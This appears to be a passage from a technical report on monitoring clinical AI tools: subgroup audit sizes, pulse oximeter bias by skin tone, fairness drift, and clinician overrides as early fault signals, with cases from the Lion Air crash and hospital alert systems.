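Each subgroup has fewer cases than the whole, and a guarantee for a small subgroup can require a very large audit. deVadoss (2026) calculated the audit size needed in *Conformance as a Distribution*. In the paper's fourth study, an AI system fails on 15% of cases in one subgroup and 2% of all others. An auditor wants to certify that the failure rate is below 5%, with at most a 2.5% chance of certifying a system that does not meet this threshold. In an audit of 400 random cases, the system passes if it fails on 11 or fewer.

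| Subgroup's share of cases | Overall failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 cases | Total cases needed to certify a sound subgroup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.13% | 84.9% | 100.0% | 31,200 |
| 2% | 2.26% | 80.1% | 100.0% | 15,600 |
| 5% | 2.65% | 62.8% | 99.8% | 6,240 |
| 10% | 3.30% | 33.0% | 91.0% | 3,120 |
| 20% | 4.60% | 4.2% | 9.0% | 1,560 |

The subgroup fails at three times the 5% threshold in every row, yet the system usually passes the overall audit when the subgroup is small. A larger audit makes this more likely because the true overall rate is below 5% and a larger sample measures it more precisely. An auditor needs 312 subgroup cases for an 80% chance of certifying a subgroup that fails on only 2% of cases. The last column shows how many cases a random audit has to include to contain 312 from the subgroup, which is 31,200 if the subgroup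 makes up 1% of all cases.

deVadoss concludes that an ordinary overall audit is no evidence at all about a subgroup. That is fair for small groups. Even without a single failure, an auditor needs 72 cases from a group to certify it at these levels, and an audit of 400 contains about four from a group with a 1% share. It is too strong for a group with a 20% share, where the overall audit rejects the system 96% of the time. The figures are exact calculations from assumed failure rates, and deVadoss tested no real system. The cost also falls sharply if the auditor can tell in advance which cases belong to the subgroup. A hospital that wants 312 labelled scans from scanner B can select them directly, and the scanner produces that many in about six days.

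Splitting the data into subgroups also increases the number of comparisons. Suppose the hospital has 20 scanners and divides its patients by sex and into five age bands. This gives 200 groups, with an average of five scans a day each. If the error rate triples in only one group, such as women over 70 on one machine, the overall rate rises by 0.04 percentage points. The team would need 2.16 million scans, almost six years' worth, to detect that rise. Testing that group alone would take 100 scans, or 20 days' worth. But if the team applies the limit of ten errors in 100 scans to all 200 groups, it should expect an average of 1.4 false alarms per round of tests, even if no group's error rate has risen.

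The Bonferroni correction works here even though patients in different groups may share a scanner. It keeps the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5% by raising the limit from 10 to 13 errors, but this lowers the chance of detecting the tripled error rate in 100 scans from 77% to 42%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would help little if only one group has failed.

A team can divide the permitted false alarms unequally. deVadoss notes that the overall guarantee still holds if the shares add up to no more than the total. If the maintenance log shows an update on scanner B, the team can reserve half of the 5% for one test of that scanner. Nine errors in 100 scans would then raise the alarm, and a tripled error rate would trigger it 86% of the time. The team has to choose the shares before it looks at the results.

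Repeating the tests every month creates the same problem over time. deVadoss compares three rules for a system that must be certified 24 times, each time with an audit of 400 cases. The system is sound in some rounds and fails at exactly the 5% threshold in others.

- Halving the permitted error after each round keeps the chance of ever certifying an unsound system at about 1%, but it certifies only 21% of the sound ones.
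- Using the same permitted error every time certifies 94% of the sound systems, with at least one false certification in 23% of the simulated sequences.
- A method called α-investing starts with a budget of permitted error, spends part of it on each test and earns some back with each certification. It certifies 92% of the sound systems. At least one false certification occurs in 34% of sequences, but the method limits the proportion of false certifications and not the chance of a single one.

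Monitoring produces alarms instead of certifications, so α-investing suits a team that can tolerate an occasional false alarm as long as most alarms are real.

### Searching for groups nobody defined

A team can only test the groups it has thought of. A system's error rate may be the same for each of these groups but higher for a combination of them, a problem researchers call fairness gerrymandering. Suppose the error rate is 7% for older women and younger men, and 1% for younger women and older men. If the four groups are the same size, the rate is 4% for women as a whole, and also for men, older patients and younger patients.

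One way to search the data for failing groups is to mark each labelled decision as right or wrong and fit a decision tree that predicts the errors. The algorithm tests every available feature, splits the cases at the point where the error rates on the two sides differ most, and repeats this within each part. At the example hospital, it might split first by scanner and then by software version. The tree can only find groups that the recorded features describe, so it would miss this fault if nobody had recorded which scanner was used.

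For images, a team can group the embeddings so that similar images fall into the same cluster. It then calculates the error rate in each cluster, and a radiologist looks at the clusters with the highest rates to find out what their images have in common. A cluster might turn out to contain patients with pacemakers, which the hospital's records had no field for. But some clusters have no recognisable meaning, and the team can do little about those.

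Any search for a failing group is prone to false discoveries because it picks the worst result from many. If the true error rate is 4% in each of 200 groups, and each group has 100 cases, the worst group will typically show about ten errors instead of the expected four. The team should therefore search one part of the data and test the group it finds on another part or on new cases. If the search produces only one candidate, the second test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

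A more ambitious method, multicalibration, requires the model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies in every group that a chosen set of rules can define. deVadoss warns that the team must choose the rules in advance, and that it needs more cases as the number of groups grows or the smallest group shrinks.

### Pulse oximeters and skin colour

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, researchers first reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high in healthy volunteers with dark skin. The error was largest at low oxygen levels, where accuracy matters most.

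In 2020, researchers in Michigan measured how often this happens in hospitals. They compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured in arterial blood taken within ten minutes. The patients were either on extra oxygen at the University of Michigan's hospital or in intensive care at 178 hospitals. Among readings between 92% and 96%, which usually reassure doctors, the researchers counted how often the true level was below 88%. This dangerous lack of oxygen, which the oximeter misses, is called occult hypoxemia. The last column below combines their counts.

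| | Black patients | White patients | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 5.3% |
| 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 7.3% |

The oximeters missed low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in White patients, but the combined rates are close to the rates for White patients because they supplied most of the measurements. Adjusting the Michigan figures for patients' age, sex and circulatory condition hardly changed them.

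Later studies found the gap in other patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, occult hypoxemia appeared in 9.6% of measurements in Black children and 5.8% in White children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found the same gap on the general wards of US veterans' hospitals. Readings there were also less precise for Black patients, so subtracting a fixed amount would not fully correct them. The evidence on harm is weaker. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a review of many such studies, found that patients with occult hypoxemia did worse fairly consistently, but that there was too little evidence for firm conclusions about racial differences in clinical outcomes.

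*Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, which concerns one manufacturer's devices, argues against the way the Michigan researchers and most others pooled readings from many makes and models. With pooled readings, a large error in one model could look like a fault of all oximeters. A British study from January 2026, reported in HealthDay's *Higher Peripheral Oxygen Saturation Measures Seen With Darker Skin Tone* (2026), supports the view that the device matters. Researchers tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 intensive-care patients, with 11,018 paired measurements. Readings were on average only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in patients with darker skin. But when the true level was 92% or lower, the oximeters read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of measurements in patients with darker skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% in those with lighter skin. As with the scores on scanner B, a small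 offset near a threshold had a large effect. The errors of all five oximeters also varied with the true oxygen level.

### Models and labels that depend on the same sensor

A model that uses oximeter readings will have the same gap. If it were trained on the Michigan data to estimate the risk of low oxygen, given only that the oximeter reads between 92% and 96%, it would assign every patient a risk of 5.3%. That is correct on average, but the true risk for Black patients is 11.7%, more than twice as high. Other inputs, such as breathing rate, could help if they contained independent information about oxygen. A test for drift would not detect the problem, because the sensor has had the same error since before the model's release.

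Labels from the same oximeter can hide the gap completely. Suppose true oxygen falls to a dangerous level in 100 Black and 100 White patients, and the hospital counts a case only if the oximeter shows the fall. The oximeter shows it in 70 of the Black patients and 90 of the White patients. The model gives a warning in 56 of those 70 cases and 72 of those 90, but in none of the cases the oximeter misses. The hospital calculates a sensitivity of 80% for both groups, although the true figures are 56% and 72%. Splitting the results by race would not reveal the gap, because the labels leave out the patients whose low oxygen the oximeter missed.

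Only a separate measurement can reveal such a gap. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) gives an example from sleep apnea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. Researchers at the US hospital group Mass General Brigham identified these events from airflow, then checked how many also met the usual oxygen criterion. Scoring by oxygen found roughly 20% fewer of them in Black participants than in White participants. A model trained on oxygen-based scores would underestimate how severe sleep apnea is in Black patients, and testing it against the same scores would not reveal the error.

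The separate measurement for low oxygen is a sample of arterial blood. Doctors mostly take these samples from very sick patients, so existing records contain little information about everyone else. To audit an oxygen model, a hospital may have to collect samples specifically for the audit, from enough patients with dark skin.

### The FDA's unfinished guidance

The FDA first warned of the problem in 2021, according to MedTech Dive. In 2013 it had recommended, but not required, tests on people with diverse skin tones. Sleep Review describes a study of the summaries that accompany the agency's clearances. Only 25% of the summaries since 2016 contained any of 17 search terms for race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have run tests that the summaries do not mention.

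In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, which asks manufacturers to test more people. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, it also asks them to classify those people's skin both by eye on the Monk Skin Tone scale and with an objective method. Devices that perform comparably across skin tones could carry a prominent statement saying so. If a device already on the market meets the criteria without modification, the FDA generally intends to review its new label within 30 days.

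The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters is marked "Not for implementation", and even the final version would not be binding. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported on 2 October 2026 that the final version was a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year, which means the FDA will publish it if resources permit. For now, a hospital cannot assume that an approved oximeter works equally well on all its patients.

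### Gaps that change over time

A model can also perform similarly in two groups at first and then get worse in one of them. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* calls this fairness drift and defines it as a difference between groups in how performance changes over time. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, looked for it in 1,739,666 operations at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained three models on records from 2013 to predict death, an unplanned return to hospital and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models did not use race as an input.

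The researchers then measured each model's performance every quarter by self-reported race and sex. They left one copy of each model unchanged and updated another whenever an automatic detector found that its probability calibration had worsened across all patients. The death model was updated twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times. The table shows where gaps in accuracy widened.

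| Model and groups compared | Gap without updates | Effect of the updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, Black and White patients | Widened | Accuracy rose in both groups, but the gap remained |
| Pneumonia, women and men | Widened | No clear effect on the gap |
| Death, women and men | Widened | The gap widened less |
| Readmission, women and men | Widened | The gap returned nearly to its original size |

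The gap between two groups can shrink because a model gets worse for one of them. Without updates, the pneumonia model's calibration became more similar for women and men, but only because it got worse for men. Updating the model improved calibration more for men, who accounted for 91% of the operations, so the gap stayed wider than it was without updates. A hospital should therefore track each group's performance as well as the difference between them.

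The choice of metric can also hide a failure in one subgroup. In the original test data, the pneumonia model's accuracy was 9 percentage points higher for women than for men, but its sensitivity was 18 points lower. Complications were rarer among women, and all patients had the same alarm threshold. Fewer women crossed it, which produced fewer false alarms but more missed cases. If missed pneumonia is the main concern, reporting accuracy alone would draw attention to men instead of women.

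Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They did not correct for multiple comparisons. They reported trends as significant only below the 1% level, but a hundred tests at that level would still produce about one false trend on average. Their dataset, though large, also had too few patients in some groups to measure a trend in deaths. It contains 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaska Native patients after 2013, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that is about three deaths a quarter.

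### Privacy limits on demographic data

Many hospitals have less demographic information than this. Race may be missing from the record or entered in broad categories, and records rarely include skin tone, which affects oximeter readings. Race is only a rough substitute for skin tone, since people who identify with the same race can have very different skin tones.

The law can also restrict what data a hospital collects and uses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, prohibits processing data on racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies. Results for small groups may also identify patients. A table that shows one error for a woman over 80 on a particular scanner may identify her even without a name. Hospitals can withhold counts below a minimum size, but this removes the groups for which an average is least informative. They can also combine several months of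 data, which protects privacy better but delays detecting a fault. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' privacy rules prevented Davis and colleagues from publishing the records behind their study, so outsiders cannot freely check the data for other subgroups.

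## How can repeated overrides reveal a fault before the averages do?

A radiologist often knows things that aren't in the hospital's records, such as that the patient broke a rib in the spring. When she rejects the tool's flag, she does so within minutes, about 30 days before the diagnosis arrives. A single override may reflect a hard case or her own mistake, but neither easily explains a run of overrides on one scanner.

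### What an override adds

Suppose that 24 of the example hospital's 30 daily overrides replace wrong decisions and 6 replace correct ones. The tool makes 40 errors in 1,000 decisions, so a decision has a 4% chance of being wrong before anyone reviews it. That chance is 80% (24/30) for decisions a radiologist overrides and 1.6% (16/970) for those she accepts.

The override rate depends on three quantities:

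override rate = e × s + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the tool's error rate, s is the share of wrong decisions that people override, and f is the share of correct decisions that they override. At the hospital, s is 24/40 (60%) and f is 6/960 (0.6%), which gives an override rate of 3%. If radiologists overrode the same share of wrong and correct decisions, the override rate would stay the same however many errors the tool made.

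Overrides also help interpret the other signals. The CUSUM chart of scanner B's flags raised an alarm after about four days, but either a fault or a new clinic sending high-risk smokers to that scanner could have caused it. Radiologists would accept many of the extra flags if they came from sicker patients, but would reject most if the update caused them.

Some field evidence suggests that people override a model more often when its inputs are wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls need an investigation and a model gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20. A glitch, discovered some time after the tool went into use, had replaced some counts from the county's records with zeros, making some scores wrong. The staff had also heard the call and could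 look up the family's history. They followed the tool less often when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

This was not a physical setting, and many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. The analysis was also retrospective, so it does not test whether a count of overrides would have exposed the glitch sooner. But it does support the assumption behind such a count that people override the model more often when it has bad data.

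### An override missing from the defect log

Even a well-founded override does little to help others if the record omits it. An aircraft accident in Indonesia is an example, although it involved conventional, fixed-rule automation rather than AI.

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX was due to fly from Bali to Jakarta with a newly replaced angle-of-attack sensor. It measures the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Bellamy (2019) reports in Aviation Today that the sensor had a 21-degree error when it arrived from a repair company. The aircraft also had an automatic function, MCAS, that adjusts the tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack is high. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training mentioned MCAS.

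*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), describes the flight. Just after take-off, the captain's control column began to shake, which warns that the aircraft is close to stalling, and it kept shaking until landing about 96 minutes later. The captain compared his display with the standby instrument, concluded that his own was wrong, and left the flying to the first officer. After the trim, which adjusts the tail, had pushed the nose down three times without a command from the pilots, he switched off the electric trim. He switched it back on a few minutes later, but the movement returned almost immediately, so he switched it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

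The captain had compared independent instruments and, in effect, tested the automation by switching it off and on. But his entry in the maintenance log listed only a pressure light and two warnings, about disagreeing airspeed and altitude readings. He left out the shaking control column, the automatic trim and his use of the switches, which were back in their normal position after landing. KNKT attributes the omissions to his incomplete understanding of how the symptoms were connected.

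The engineer in Jakarta followed the procedure for altitude readings that disagree, which did not include a test of the angle-of-attack values, and released the aircraft. The captain had also filed an electronic safety report that mentioned trim running in the wrong direction. The airline's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning. By then the aircraft had crashed on its next flight, which took off at about 6:20 with 189 people on board. The pilots on that flight had countered MCAS more than 20 times in about five minutes.

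A complete log entry might not have prevented the crash. KNKT also found that a software error had disabled a message that would have warned of disagreement between the angle-of-attack sensors and led the engineer to check their values. The main lesson for designers of override logs is that the captain recorded the symptoms he thought important but left out his own action. The flight recorder had captured the switch-off at 14:28:08 UTC, but the engineer worked from the maintenance log.

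### What to record

Software should therefore log the override itself, without relying on the person to report it. The table shows a possible entry for scanner B.

| Item | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Score 0.71, flagged, tool version 4.2 | Separates rejected flags from findings that the tool missed |
| Context | Emergency department, low-dose protocol, night shift | Allows counts by place and type of scan |
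| Device | Scanner B, software version 7.1 | Links a change to a machine or an update |
| Person | Radiologist 6 | Shows whether a rise comes from one reader or many |
| Reason | "Edge of a rib, no nodule" | Indicates the kind of error |
| Final action | Flag rejected, no follow-up | Records what the person did, whatever they thought the cause was |
| Chances to override | All 50 scans reviewed that day, including the 46 accepted | Turns a count into a rate |

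Teams can easily forget to record accepted decisions, because they don't look like events. Without them, teams cannot interpret the number of overrides. Four or five overrides a day on scanner B are three times the usual rate if it produces 50 scans a day, but normal if it has taken over another machine's work and produces 150. The denominator excludes decisions that nobody reviews, because nobody has a chance to override them. For a driverless car with a safety driver, it could be the kilometres driven with the driver on duty or, for a rare situation such as roadworks, the number of encounters.

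The log also needs to record both the flags radiologists reject and the tumours they add. If the update had lowered scanner B's scores, radiologists would have had fewer flags to reject and more missed tumours to add. A log of rejected flags alone would have shown fewer overrides while the tool was missing more cancers.

The reason for an override is the hardest item to collect. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, found that many of the reasons doctors gave were that the alert was inaccurate. A monitoring team needs to know this, but other users often couldn't see the reasons. Many entries are also empty or useless. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, which covers two Saudi hospitals, users chose no reason for 37.7% of the alerts they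 overrode. The other items should therefore be informative enough without a reason.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, also proposes that hospitals monitor disagreement between clinicians and AI and document why clinicians accept or reject its output. The reasons for accepting could be useful too, since a radiologist might accept a flag only because a second scan costs little. *Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests also tracking the number of IT tickets and how long people take to process the AI's output. If radiologists spend longer on each scan from one machine, they may have begun to doubt the tool before they override it more often. For now, hospitals get much of this information only through what Luis and colleagues describe as informal feedback and occasional audits.

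### Eighteen overrides in four days

After the update, the tool makes four extra errors a day on scanner B. If the radiologists catch three of them, overrides on that scanner rise from 1.5 to 4.5 a day, or from 3% to 9% of its scans.

Over four days, scanner B produces 200 scans. At the usual rate, the team would expect 6 overrides, but it counts 18. If overrides follow a Poisson distribution, the chance of 18 or more on a scanner that is working normally is about 6 in 100,000. No single radiologist is likely to notice, though, because if nine of them share the work equally, each overrides only two scans from scanner B.

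The hospital-wide count rises only slightly, to 132 overrides in four days when the team would expect 120. The difference is about one standard deviation, which is √120, or about 11. Even without a fault, the count would reach 132 or more in about 15% of four-day periods.

The expected number of overrides should take into account who reads the scans. Suppose one radiologist reads every scan from scanner B that week, and she normally overrides 6% of decisions on any machine. The team should then expect 12 overrides. The chance of 18 or more is now about 6%, so 18 overrides are weak evidence of a fault. When several radiologists read the scans, the team can multiply each one's number of scans by their usual override rate and add up the results.

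Overrides of related cases are also weaker evidence than the same number of overrides of independent cases. If a patient with a pacemaker has three scans in a week and the tool misreads the pacemaker each time, the radiologist overrides the tool three times for the same reason. The team can count that patient once.

### Splitting and speed

With the previous section's methods, the hospital would detect the fault on day 32 from scanner B's outcomes and on day 52 from the outcomes of all scanners together. Scanner B's override count gives an alarm on about day 4, which is 48 days earlier than the overall error rate. The alarm comes earlier because the team looks at scanner B separately and does not have to wait for diagnoses. Comparing these dates with the alarm date for overrides across all scanners separates the two effects.

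| | Overrides | Confirmed outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| All scanners together | Day 29 | Day 52 |
| Scanner B alone | Day 4 | Day 32 |

The update raises the hospital's overall override rate from 3.0% to 3.3%. The team needs 9 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 0.003², or 29,100 scans, for that change to reach three standard errors, which takes 29 days. A hospital that already tracks overall outcomes would detect the fault 23 days sooner by tracking overall overrides instead, or 20 days sooner by splitting the outcomes. Switching to overrides and splitting them would save 48 days, slightly more than the two separate gains combined.

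These dates are approximate because the number of scans differs between cells. For scanner B alone, the outcome alarm uses two days of scans and the override alarm uses four. With four days of scans for both, the outcome alarm would come on day 34, and the difference would be exactly the 30 days the hospital waits for a diagnosis.

An earlier alarm matters even though the radiologists correct the decisions they override, because the fault behind those overrides also causes errors they miss. Of the four extra errors a day, they miss one. An alarm on day 4 instead of day 52 would spare the radiologists about 144 corrections and, more importantly, spare patients about 48 uncorrected errors.

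### Many contexts, many chances of a false alarm

The chance of 6 in 100,000 applies only if the team decided in advance to look at scanner B alone. If it watches all 20 scanners and reacts to the worst one, the chance that at least one healthy scanner shows 18 or more overrides is about 20 times as high, or roughly 1 in 900. If it also counts overrides by ward, protocol and radiologist, for 200 contexts in all, the same correction gives about 1%, which is low enough that the result would still be convincing.

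A team with 20 scanners needs to set the alarm limit at 15 overrides per scanner to keep the chance of any false alarm in a four-day period below 5%. A fault that triples a scanner's override rate produces 18 overrides on average in that period, and the count reaches the limit in 79% of cases. With 200 contexts, the limit for scanner B rises to 17 and the chance of an alarm by day 4 falls to 62%.

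These limits apply to a single check of the data. A team that checks every day can use a CUSUM chart for each scanner, as it did for flags. With a usual rate of 1.5 overrides a day and a faulty rate of 4.5, the reference value k is (4.5 − 1.5)/ln 3, or about 2.7. After the update, the running total rises by about 1.8 a day on average. With a limit of 8, the alarm comes after a little over five days on average. The average time between false alarms is at least 3⁸ days for each scanner, or about 18 years, so 20 scanners would produce at most about one false alarm a year.

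### Pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic

Hospitals have used overrides to look for faults mainly in the rule-based alerts of electronic patient records. These alerts appear when a patient's data meet a written condition. An interruptive alert is one that pops up while someone is working. Rule-based alerts are simpler than AI models but can also go wrong without an error message.

In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025), Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues screened about 1,500 interruptive alerts at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, using data from January to June 2023. They left out warnings about drug interactions and allergies. They defined the override rate as the share of displayed alerts that users did not accept or acknowledge. This rate cannot reveal an alert that should have appeared but didn't.

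The researchers ranked the overridden alerts in two ways. First, they used only the number of alerts and how fast that number changed, looking for points where the frequency began to at least double or halve. Second, they split the data by hospital site, user role and department before ranking the alerts. Both methods showed the same trends. The first was easier to carry out and explain, while the second showed where the overrides occurred and who was responsible for most of them. A panel of more than thirty doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff then reviewed the top alerts.

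Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Eight of them were stable, and several had design faults. One asked doctors to verify a patient's medications and appeared if they opened the record before the pharmacist had finished. Users overrode it 99% of the time. Another, about suicide risk, appeared when the patient's long-term problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, even if it was unrelated to the current admission. Several more existed to satisfy regulations.

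Overrides of the other three alerts had risen sharply, and the researchers investigated one of them, which warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, and came to account for almost 10% of all overrides. A technical group found no error in the alert's logic and no change to the software. But around that time the hospital group had ended universal masking for Covid-19 and required masks only around high-risk patients. Many nurses at the site were new and considered the alert outside their job, since its designers had meant it for infection-control staff. The researchers recommended showing it only to those staff, in a form that would not interrupt their work.

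This resembles concept drift, because the software stayed the same while the correct response to the same patient changed. A team inspecting only the code would have found nothing wrong. The study also shows a limit of override rates, which averaged 95.0% for the eight stable alerts, 95.3% for the three rising ones and 74.9% for all the others. A rate of 95% cannot triple, as scanner B's did, so a team also has to watch the number of overrides.

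The study is modest evidence that override counts find real faults. The researchers investigated one of the three rising alerts in depth, did not compare the overrides with patients' outcomes, and gave no figures for the alert after its redesign. They also did not measure how long the problem had lasted before someone noticed it.

### Faults described in angry comments

A count of overrides can show that people are rejecting a decision more often, and the comments they leave may show why. A student at Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, noticed while reading overrides that some comments sounded furious. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018) then tested in *Cranky comments* whether such comments could be used to find broken alerts.

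Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules triggered at least once, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments per rule, 4,868 in total, and checked them against the patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the findings. They classified 62 of the 120 rules as broken, meaning that the rule had triggered at least once contrary to its stated logic. Another 13 worked as written but ignored an important fact in a patient's record.

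Three rules illustrate how specific the comments could be:

- An alert warned of low potassium in patients on the heart drug digoxin. Doctors objected that the potassium level was normal. The rule also triggered when the laboratory had entered a word, such as "hemolyzed" for a damaged blood sample, where the rule needed a number. After a correction, the alerts fell from 977 a week to 474.
- Another alert recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one. "He is on beta blocker!" wrote one doctor. The rule did not recognise carvedilol, because the drug database listed it in a separate class.
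- A third alert called for blood tests in patients on cyclosporine, including patients who used it only as eye drops.

The 75 faulty rules are 27% of all 282. The true share could be higher, since nobody examined the rules with fewer than ten comments. But the definition of "broken" was broad. A rule that failed once in 50 sampled cases counted the same as one that failed every time.

The researchers also tried three ways to rank the rules so that a team could start with those most likely to be faulty. A random order would put 12 or 13 faulty rules among the first 20.

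| Ranking by | Faulty rules in the top 20 | Chance that a faulty rule ranks above a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that received a comment | 8 | 49% |
| Share of comments with angry words or punctuation | 16 | 72% |
| Share of comments that a trained text classifier selected | 17 | 74% |

The poor result for the first ranking does not count against the method used for scanner B, because the study did not test that method. Aaron and colleagues counted comments, not overrides, and users may comment often on a justified alert, for example to explain an exception. The study also compared different rules with each other, whereas the hospital team compares scanner B with its own earlier rate.

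Comments can also reveal faults that a comparison over time would miss. A rule that has never worked has a steady override rate, so a CUSUM chart that uses this rate as its baseline will not raise an alarm. The digoxin rule might have kept producing hundreds of unnecessary alerts a week without any change that a chart could detect. The comments averaged only 25 characters, so the hospital group thought it feasible to read them all every day. It chose not to use the classifier and began emailing all the comments to its alert team daily, with the angry ones highlighted.

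### Has anyone measured the lead time?

No published study appears to have directly measured how much earlier override counts reveal a fault than outcome metrics do. The 28-day gap between the two alarms for scanner B comes from invented rates, and the alert studies show only that overrides can lead people to real faults.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026), the closest study, did not test overrides as a warning signal, but it supports the general idea that a team can learn of a decline before the labels arrive. It followed four AI systems in routine clinical use at a large healthcare organisation. Missing inputs and data delays gave early signs of trouble, while monitoring based on outcomes had to wait for labels and paperwork. Probability calibration often worsened before the systems' ability to rank patients did. The main analysis grouped the data by month, which is too coarse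 to show whether an alarm came on day 4 or day 20.

The Aberdeen mammography study offers indirect evidence. Before the software upgrade, the program's monthly recall rate was at most about 9 percentage points above that of the first human reader. After the upgrade, the difference was at least 16 points. A count of disagreements for each machine would probably have risen within the first month, long before the women's diagnoses could have revealed a problem. But the readers never saw the program's output, so these disagreements were not overrides. Readers who see a program's recommendation may go along with it because of automation bias.

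How much sooner overrides reveal the fault than outcomes do depends on how many of the new errors people catch. If radiologists overrode only one of the four extra errors a day on scanner B, the team would need about 655 scans, or 13 days, to detect the fault with the three-standard-error rule. That is still faster than using outcomes. If the radiologists caught only one in eight, the team would need 52 days, and the outcomes for scanner B would reveal the fault first. The two signals take equally long when the radiologists catch about one in six.

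Overrides also give less of a head start when outcomes arrive sooner. If the hospital could confirm every diagnosis by the next day, two days of outcomes from scanner B would trigger an alarm on day 3, a day before the override count would. A driverless car's collisions are known at once, but they are so rare that a safety driver's interventions could still reveal a fault sooner.

A hospital with good logs could measure how much earlier overrides reveal a fault than averages do. It would collect past faults with known starting dates, such as software updates that raised the error rate, and calculate when overrides and averages would each have triggered an alarm, with the same false-alarm rate for both. The collection would have to include faults that led to no overrides, because if the hospital selected only faults discovered through overrides, overrides would seem to reveal every fault.

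## When does an override rate mislead?

The fault on scanner B showed up in the override count because radiologists caught three of the four extra errors a day. Suppose instead that they begin to trust the tool more around the time of the update, and the share of its errors they catch drops from 60% to 20%. The tool now makes 6 errors a day on scanner B. The radiologists catch 1.2 of them and override 0.3 correct decisions, which adds up to 1.5 overrides a day. This is the same rate as before the update, so a chart of overrides would show nothing unusual. But the radiologists now miss 4.8 errors a day, up from 0.8.

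The override rate is e × s + (1 − e) × f, where e is the tool's error rate, s is the share of its wrong decisions that people override, and f is the share of its correct decisions that they override. Because s and f depend largely on the people, the override rate can change while the tool stays the same. A new radiologist on scanner B who rejected 7% of the tool's correct decisions instead of 0.6% would triple the overrides to about 4.5 a day, as the faulty update did.

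| What changes | Effect on the override rate | Evidence that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists trust the tool more, or have less time for each scan | Falls, or stays level while errors increase | Reading times, results on planted test cases |
| Staff get so many warnings that they dismiss them unread | Rises towards 100% | Seconds between a warning and its dismissal |
| New staff arrive | Rises or falls | A separate rate for each person |
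| A new interface needs more clicks to reject a decision | Falls on the day of the change | The interface version in the log |
| People work around the tool | Usually falls | The share of results that nobody opened |
| People reject correct decisions | Rises | Confirmed diagnoses for overridden cases |

An override rate can be especially misleading when staff work around the tool. A radiologist who has given up on it may report every scan without opening the tool's result. If the software logs each unopened result as accepted, her override rate falls to zero.

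### Clinicians who follow wrong advice

A catch rate of 20% is plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the mammography experiment mentioned earlier, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers classified 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

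The experiment shows that radiologists at every level are prone to automation bias, but a hospital can't use it to predict how large the effect will be. Almost a third of the suggestions in the main set were wrong, far more than a real product would produce, and no patient depended on the answers.

A tool can also mislead people by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study, ten British breast-screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI. The study was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors, but it suggests that overrides would be a weaker signal if the update had lowered scanner B's scores. When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist has no flag to reject, whereas a false flag at least marks a spot she can check.

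Training may not solve the problem. In a randomised trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the suggestions for three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether the training helped. In another experiment, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. A second reader who sees the first reader's verdict may therefore be no more independent than one who sees the tool's.

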